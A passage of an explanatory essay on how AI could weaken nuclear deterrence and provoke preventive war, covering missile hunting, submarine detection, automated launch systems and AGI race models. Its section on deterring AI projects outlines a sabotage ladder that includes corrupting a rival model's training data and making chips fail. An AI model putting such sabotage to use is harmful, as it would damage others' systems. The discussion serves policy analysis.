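Strategic stability could weaken well before anyone can carry out a perfect first strike, because an attacker doesn't have to expect complete success to be tempted. Suppose a leader believes there is a probability *w* that the enemy is about to launch all 100 of its single-warhead missiles, and that striking first would destroy a fraction *p* of them. Waiting exposes the country to 100*w* warheads on average, while striking first exposes it to 100 × (1 − *p*). Striking first therefore appears to reduce the country's losses once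 *w* is greater than 1 − *p*. If a strike would destroy half the missiles, *w* has to exceed 50 per cent, but if it would destroy 99 in 100, *w* has to exceed only 1 per cent. This comparison leaves out the millions of people the strike itself would kill, which most leaders would find a powerful reason to wait.

### Why hidden missiles might stay hidden

Past hunts for mobile missiles have gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. A later survey for the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one real launcher, rather than a decoy or an ordinary truck. Sensors and software are far better now, but the 2026 hunt in Iran still lasted months. A first strike against nuclear missiles would have to succeed before their crews could fire them. It would also be much harder for American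 drones to circle over China, which has strong air defences.

A mobile launcher can drive away after the attacker has found it. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position by the time a missile arrives half an hour later. If one warhead can wreck a launcher within 4 kilometres, covering the whole circle would take about 25 warheads. Firing from a submarine ten minutes away would reduce the number to about three, and an attacker that could send the launcher's new position to the missile in flight might need only one. The attacker therefore has to track launchers continuously or fire from nearby. It would need fewer warheads if the launcher had to stay on roads.

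Decoys are another cheap protection. Suppose a country adds 900 convincing dummies to its 100 launchers and the attacker has 500 warheads. If the attacker can't tell them apart and aims one warhead at each of 500 targets, about 50 real launchers will escape. If better AI can rule out nine dummies in ten, only 190 possible targets remain and the attacker has enough warheads for all of them. How well decoys work therefore depends largely on whether the software for recognising them improves faster than they do. The defender has the advantage of knowing which targets are real, and it can attack the attacker's sensors or feed them misleading data.

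*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that suggested such measures, along with stronger silos. The report argued that the instability AI causes is not completely unsolvable, but warned that these measures could deepen mutual suspicion and lead to accidental escalation. For example, if a country blinds a satellite to protect its launchers, its rival may think an attack has begun.

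AI can recover a faint signal from ocean noise, but only if the sound reaches a microphone. Covering the deep ocean with sensors would take years, which would give an enemy time to notice and respond. The enemy could also cut the sensors' cables. Chinese experts already see vulnerabilities in the US undersea surveillance system, according to Military Times.

The greater danger may be that existing sensors already record traces of submarines that nobody has learned to recognise. If so, a software breakthrough could expose the submarines within days. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, lists new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that AI agents could attack with thousands of cheap attempts. Governments would need far longer to replace their submarines. The United States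 began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

Generous and colleagues recommend preparing a wider range of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could disable them all, though they admit this could set off an arms race. Their argument gives governments a reason to prepare for a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that one is likely. A government that had made one would have good reason to keep it secret, so public evidence might not reveal it. On that evidence, submarines in the deep ocean still seem hard to find, and a small force of truck-mounted missiles facing the United States is in more danger.

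### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent studies of AI and nuclear weapons by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that many of these researchers worry that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, so it has fewer to spare if its missiles are found than the United States and Russia, which each have around 1,800 deployed and thousands more in storage.

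Gerald Brown, a former US State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears a rapid American strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China must consider an extreme case in which the United States combines AI reconnaissance, precise weapons and missile defence. The last two columns of the survivor table cover this combination.

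Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science described a hypothetical scenario in which the United States uses AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". A faster decision would not help find a mobile missile, but it could help hit one, since a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes but only 1 kilometre in 90 seconds. Speed matters less in a surprise attack, because the attacker can take as long as it likes to decide.

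The review is good evidence that these fears are common among Chinese researchers, but much weaker evidence that the fears are correct. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review doesn't show that AI can already find China's missiles and doesn't include any official statement from Beijing. The studies also aren't 100 independent assessments. Saalman notes that Western writing about AI and nuclear systems informs Chinese academic work on the subject, so Chinese studies can repeat an American think tank's speculation, which people in Washington can then cite as evidence of what China believes.

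Some Chinese researchers also see benefits. The Tsinghua report argued that when rivals distrust each other, better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing. For example, a satellite that can find launchers can also confirm that nobody is preparing them for war. But the report also argued that AI could do harm by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even without making a successful first strike possible.

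### How a false fear could still cause harm

A government that believes its missiles are vulnerable, even wrongly, can send launchers out of their bases in a crisis so that they are harder to find. But launchers in the field are harder to guard, and the rival may see their departure as preparation for an attack. China probably keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. This makes an accidental launch less likely in peacetime, but joining the two in a crisis would take time and might frighten the United States.

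The government could also build more weapons. If AI raises the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 99 per cent, a country needs 1,000 launchers instead of 100 for an average of ten to survive. A rival that doubts its own AI is nearly that good will see a tenfold increase but no defensive reason for it. China's arsenal is growing more slowly than that, but forecasts put it at about 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says it could reach around 1,500 by 2035.

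This growth began about a decade ago, before today's AI systems existed, so AI can't have been the main original reason for it. Fear of AI could still make China less willing to stop. China has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and US intelligence says about a third of the silos at its new missile bases contain intercontinental missiles, according to Liang (2026). An attacker that can't tell which silos are full has to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed.

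Launch on warning is the most dangerous response. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. It no longer matters how many missiles would survive a strike, because the silos would already be empty, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Saalman reports that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that China wants for its nuclear forces, and that it also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Those capabilities would make launch on warning possible, but they don't prove that China has adopted it.

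### The Soviet dead hand

An attacker can also prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it or by cutting their communications. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games in which some groups of players could use a cyberattack to exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

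The Soviet Union prepared for this danger with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which entered service in the 1980s. Once someone had switched it on, its sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the officer still had to order the launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it still existed.

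The case for such a system is that an enemy gains nothing by killing the leadership if retaliation will follow anyway. A president who trusts the system to retaliate could also wait to see whether a warning is false, when they might otherwise launch for fear of being killed first. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own AI-based system because new weapons leave less time to respond. AI Frontiers estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect later than ordinary missiles, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide.

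Perimeter protects the order to retaliate, but not the weapons. If AI helped an enemy find and destroy the missiles, the officer in the bunker would have nothing to launch. The system also deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret, so its main use at the time may have been to reassure Soviet leaders. A fully automatic version would remove the officer, the last person able to recognise a mistake. Designers couldn't test it in a real nuclear war, and an enemy might break into it.

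### Making threats believable by removing choice

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a government might use automation to support aggression. Suppose a nuclear power invades a small country and threatens to use nuclear weapons if anyone helps the victim. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could provoke nuclear retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver sees that swerving is now the only way to avoid a crash. A machine programmed to launch if anyone helps the victim could make the invader's threat believable in the same way.

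They tested this idea on three groups in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning a nuclear response. In later versions of the story, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Either Russia's leaders would control the launch, or an AI system would carry it out automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. In the story, British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

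In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part, and about half saw each version of the nuclear threat. About 1,060 more took part in February 2024, after Schwartz and Horowitz had removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and its counterpart in the other version. They expected this to make any effect of automation harder to find. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the threat that people would carry out.

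| Group | Believed chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat | Believed risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (0.6 points higher) | Lower: about 9 points fewer supported defiance | No significant difference (1.6 points higher) |

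Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but their detailed results are less consistent. Members of the public found automated threats more believable, but in the second, stricter test they weren't significantly less willing to defy them. The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat, even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved.

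The size of the effect on MPs also depends on the measure. The automated nuclear threat moved their average answer by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale compared with Putin's vague warning. Automation accounted for 0.18 points of this and the openly nuclear threat for the rest. Schwartz and Horowitz also compared the share of MPs who supported defiance, which was about 13 percentage points lower under the automated threat. Automation accounted for about 9 of those points, or roughly ten people in a group of 117.

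A threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically deters an adversary only if the adversary believes the system is really automated, which is hard to prove when automation is a software setting. The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A government making such a threat would also risk an accidental launch by its own system. If the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of launching by mistake, the chance over a 90-day crisis would be about 9 per cent. The groups drawn from the public noticed this danger, which could either discourage a government from building such a system or make the threat more frightening. The experiments suggest a reason why a government might automate, but they don't show that any government intends to.

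### AI in nuclear command today

No government is publicly known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and several have pledged to keep that decision in human hands. AI Frontiers argues that governments have little reason to hand it to AI, because political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, rarely want to give up their most important decision. It adds that none of the Chinese military requests that Probasco and colleagues examined involved using AI in nuclear decisions. Those requests were unclassified, however, and a government would probably keep such a project secret.

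Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the president must make the decision to launch, but that AI has to be present throughout nuclear command and control and would greatly improve warning and detection. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology expects AI to shape everything that informs leaders' decisions about whether to launch, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

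It is hard to tell how far this has gone. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. But Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work, though the Pentagon was still making progress in areas such as protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack. The two accounts may partly reflect different ideas of what counts as a nuclear system, since the same satellite can support both conventional and nuclear war.

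Saalman found specific uses of AI in official documents and in technical, media and industry reports. In the United States, they include checking equipment for faults, planning the maintenance of B-52 bombers and helping to manage the nuclear stockpile. In China, they include early-warning systems, bombers and the guidance of the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Most of these uses have little direct effect on the decision to launch, but early warning has much more because it influences whether leaders believe they are under attack.

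Computers have influenced that belief before. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Officials fed it mostly information that fitted their existing belief in American aggression, which biased its assessments. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

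## Could the race for stronger AI cause a preventive war?

The Soviet officials who used VRYAN feared an attack that might come at any moment. If a government strikes first because it believes an attack is imminent, the strike is pre-emptive. A government starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker years later and would rather fight now. A country can provoke a preventive war simply by growing stronger, and a large lead in AI might make a country much stronger.

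### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that both know how a war would end should prefer to agree on that result without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. A deal can fail because a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this problem is worst when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

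Suppose two states share the income from a disputed region, worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would have a 0.7 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.2 in the second period. The winner keeps all the income from then on, and fighting costs the declining state 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state.

If there is no war, the most the declining state's rival can offer it today is the whole 1. In the second period, the rival has to offer only enough to make war pointless, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state, which fights because war is worth more to it than that.

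If war also costs the rival 0.1, the rival expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from it. Both states would do better than by fighting if the rival promised to hand over 0.4 in the second period and kept its promise, because the declining state would get 1.4 and the rival 0.6. But when the second period arrives, the rival can break its promise and hand over only 0.1. The declining state can foresee this, so the promise doesn't prevent the war.

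| Change to the example | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| The chance of winning later falls only to 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| War costs 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| War costs 0.5, and losing to the rival is worth −0.3 in the second period | 0.81 | 0.7 | War |

The second row shows why a gradual decline is safer than a sudden one. In the third row, war does much more damage, as a nuclear war would. The declining state has no reason to fight later, so its rival can leave it with nothing in the second period. Even so, it does better by keeping today's 1 than by fighting now. With these chances of winning, war stops being worthwhile once the damage exceeds 0.4.

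### What a state might fear from a rival's AI

The technology most likely to cause such a shift is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence would far exceed people at that work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage that superintelligence might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its army, but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear those weapons either, perhaps because it could find every submarine or shoot down every missile.

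A state with a strategic monopoly could promise not to abuse it, but nobody could make it keep the promise. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war especially plausible if a state will not or cannot credibly commit to not using AGI to dominate its rivals.

Leaders would have to decide before they knew what the rival's AI could do. Suppose that, in the original example, the AI has a probability *b* of cutting the declining state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Peace is then worth 1.6 − 0.5*b*, so the state fights only if it thinks *b* is above 0.6.

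In the last row of the table, losing to the rival is worse than getting nothing, whether the loss comes through war or through the rival's peaceful rise. A ruling party that expects its rival to overthrow it might see things this way and choose even a very destructive war. Karl Mueller of RAND, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. A comment under the forum post *ai takeoff and nuclear war* warns against treating states as single decision-makers. A leader who would lose power in a peaceful decline may gain from a war that is terrible for the country.

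### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project might be able to stop it without a full-scale war. In their paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt, and Wang argue that the great powers can deter one another from seeking a strategic monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, a common name for nuclear deterrence between great powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they published the paper.

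The argument is that a rival has reason to fear a project to build superintelligence whether or not the builders can control the result. If they lose control, every country is in danger, and if they keep it, the rival is at their mercy. The rival will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and once every government understands this, none should attempt one.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with spying on a developer's staff and messages. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations are a step higher, followed by missile strikes on data centres. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top.

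Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary, but that the option of using them makes a project almost impossible to protect. A data centre above ground can't survive a hypersonic missile. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would see it on satellite images and would not wait for it to succeed. They say they are describing the position the great powers are already in, and deny advocating attacks.

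Sabotage could prevent the war in the example. Suppose the declining state can sabotage its rival's project at a small loss of 0.05 and keep its own chance of winning at 0.7. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55, compared with 1.3 from fighting. But this depends heavily on how reliable sabotage is. If it works less than half the time, peace is worth less than 1.3 and the state is better off going to war.

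### Would the threat keep the peace?

Before starting a preventive war, a government would have to know how far its rival's AI project had got. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about this would be unreliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced system in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, because a single undisclosed flaw in iPhones or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

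A spy who read a company's messages would learn what its engineers are building, but the engineers themselves often can't predict how capable a new model will be. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this unpredictability helps hide sabotage, because a disappointing model might be the result of bad luck. It also weakens deterrence, because if a company blames its own code for a training run that a rival sabotaged, its government learns nothing about the rival's willingness to attack.

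Even if a government knew exactly what its rival was doing, it would have to decide which step justified an attack. AI tends to improve from one model to the next, with no threshold as clear as a nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, so that neither side misreads an attack. Mueller sees a drawback in this, because an opponent who knows exactly where the red line is can safely go right up to it. Leaders also like to keep their options open, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats.

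The rival can also spread its computers out. Suppose it has 100 data centres of equal size and an attack destroys ten. If its computing power was doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about eight weeks. Destroying 90 would set it back more than three years, but an attack on that scale would look like the start of a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary, so sabotage can delay AI but not stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff won't last for decades. They hope that governments will use the time to agree on ways of checking each other's projects, and suggest that AI inspectors could help once development is less centralised.

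The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Developers will probably use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that this could make cyberattacks and covert sabotage much harder. A government that relied on those methods would then have only missiles left to stop a rival's project. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways of attacking AI projects through computers. They also want data centres built far from cities so that a strike kills fewer people, though this might make a government more willing to order one.

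A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter the saboteur either. Mueller and two colleagues argue that a state that is behind might gladly give up its own best AI project to destroy its rival's, because it would lose less. The leading state would have to threaten something worse, which brings both closer to war.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the case for sabotage as three claims: that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China will therefore sabotage the project, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If, for illustration, each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are, there is a 34 per cent chance that all three hold and deterrence works. There is also a 15 per cent chance that China attacks and the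 United States refuses to back down. The proposal is most dangerous in this second case, where only the last claim is wrong.

Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. A rival has less reason to attack an industry that can recover quickly. But resilience would also make it harder for the rival to stop a project it feared, so resilience would calm a rival considering sabotage only if that rival did not think its survival was at stake.

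### Why a shared disaster might not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (draft of May 2026) that governments might not slow down by themselves even if they thought that AGI could ruin everyone. In his model, two identical states compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost *I*. If the AI is safe, which has probability *π*, it yields a prize *V*, of which the second state receives a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each state loses *D*. More time for safety research raises *π*.

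The first state's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the second state's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. If *S* is below one half, a state prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. Deployment is better than nothing only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

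Suppose *I* is 1, *π* is one half and the winner takes everything, so that *S* is 0. A state then wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 2. If the disaster would cause a loss of 10, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 12, and if the loss would be 100, only for a prize above 102. With a prize of 8 and a disaster loss of 10, the first state expects to lose 2 and the second expects to lose 5. Both still hurry to deploy because the prize is above 2, even though they expect deployment to harm them. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

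Concern about safety can make this worse. Suppose one state believes that its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. If *D* is 10, going first appears to reduce its expected loss by 1, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment. It would then prefer to go first, however small the prize.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy just as soon and just as dangerously. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than losing 2. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the contest between the United States and China as a series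 of games and finds that risks that build up for both sides can create conditions for cooperation. In these models, therefore, shared danger restrains states only if each thinks the other might wait.

Tan's model is about deploying AI, and Tan shows that a different rule applies to a nuclear first strike. A state that decides against a first strike can normally expect to avoid the disaster, so the harm from the disaster, *D*, does not cancel out. If *π* is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, the gain from striking has to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*. With the same numbers as before, that threshold is 12 when *D* is 10 and 102 when *D* is 100. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain a preventive war even when it does not slow the AI race that might cause one.

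The formula also shows how a threat of sabotage is meant to work. Sabotage would harm only the state that deployed AGI, so its effect would not cancel out. An expected penalty of 5 would raise the prize needed to make going first attractive from 2 to 12. This holds only if sabotage doesn't lead to a war, which would harm both states.

### The case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in even the likely winner's interest. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change two of them. The payoffs are given as numbers, but only their order matters.

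| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice between keeping and dropping a human check on weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both states race because racing leaves less time for safety research and diplomacy, and raises the risk of nuclear escalation and preventive war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because a state that reaches AGI first may not gain enough to dominate the others.

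Even with the final payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back if the rival's choice is fixed. If the rival holds back, both options yield 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. If racing makes the rival certain to race, it yields 1. The expected payoff from holding back is 3 times the probability that the rival also holds back, so holding back is better when that probability is above one third.

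Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argued in 2025 that no full race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies released many models that anyone could download. These conditions could change quickly. A government that announces a race tells its rival that it expects to gain a decisive advantage, and that belief is the one most likely to make the rival consider an attack.

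### Would a lead last?

A preventive war makes little sense if the rival's advantage will soon disappear. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, and Soviet spies helped end its monopoly. AI may be even easier to copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that leading companies will soon be able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Competitors can also train models on a leading model's answers. If AI improves in small steps, a state one step behind may be able to defend itself, and only a state many steps behind would be helpless.

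The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an expert AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A state that started a few months earlier could then be years ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no state would dominate the others.

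A lead in AI also has to become a lead in military power. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that the fear of losing to AGI is largely mistaken. An AI may design a brilliant drone, but people still have to build the factories and train the army. More importantly, nuclear weapons protect weak countries from strong ones. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous. In Fearon's account, the stronger side usually won wars before nuclear weapons, but a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win.

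This changes the worked example, in which the stronger state could take nearly everything in the second period. If the stronger state would also lose 0.5 in a later war, it would gain only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by fighting, so it might let the weaker state keep as much as 0.7. The weaker state then has much less to fear from falling behind. AI that exposed the weaker state's nuclear forces would remove this protection, though Fearon doubts that any government could be confident of destroying them all.

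### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders act on what they expect, so a false belief in decisive advantage could still cause a war. There is little evidence about such beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. However, the scenario was imaginary, and an aggressive response need not be a military attack.

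Researchers also disagree about whether faster progress would help. In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners and gives governments less time to cooperate. In the worked example, a sudden shift is more likely to cause a war than a gradual one, which supports Brundage. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being open, but they have strong reasons to keep their best AI secret.

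China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", stealing or copying American advances and then putting them to better use. An attack would destroy the work China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND, is the most direct study of the question. It examines what makes states attack before a shift in power and applies this to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study considers how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker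 would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to stay ahead.

The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. The state that already has AGI knows that it works, and may be able to use it to attack more effectively and with smaller losses. In the worked example, this state has both the high chance of winning now and the low expected losses from war.

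### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice when their rivals were building nuclear weapons, and some attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles in response at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, so the likelihood of retaliation does not always prevent an attack. But none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and the attackers believed they could withstand the response.

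When governments expected worse retaliation, they usually held back. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor, but North Korean artillery could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul, and Washington negotiated instead. In 1969, after clashes on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet officials asked American officials how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had only a small nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack. No state is known to have started a war to destroy another country's existing nuclear arsenal.

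Governments have held back from preventive attacks even when they had less to fear. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, though some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, favoured at least threatening war. American officials also discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet case is the closest precedent for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI. It makes such a war seem less likely, although the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack.

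These cases are few, and an AI project is an easier target in one respect. Damaging a data centre leaves a country's nuclear weapons intact, so the country has less reason to use them than if an attack on its missiles threatened its ability to retaliate. Nuclear weapons also don't deter every limited attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike.

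Covert sabotage has an even clearer precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges around 2010. No war followed, but Iran soon replaced the machines. A government that expected a rival's AI program to recover as quickly would have to attack again or try something more destructive, and that rival might have hundreds of nuclear weapons.

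## How likely is such a war, and how many could it kill?

Most crises end without a war, and most wars kill far less than a tenth of humanity. The chance that AI helps to cause a catastrophic war therefore depends on three probabilities: that great powers fight each other, that their war becomes catastrophic, and that it would not have done so without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers have a 20 per cent chance of fighting in the next 20 years, that one in ten such wars would kill a tenth of humanity, and that a quarter of those would not have done so without AI. The chance of a catastrophic war is then 2 per cent, and the chance of one that AI helped to cause is 0.5 per cent.

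AI could also prevent wars. If it added 0.5 percentage points of risk and removed 0.7, the world would be slightly safer with it, even though it would still help cause some catastrophes.

### What forecasters expect

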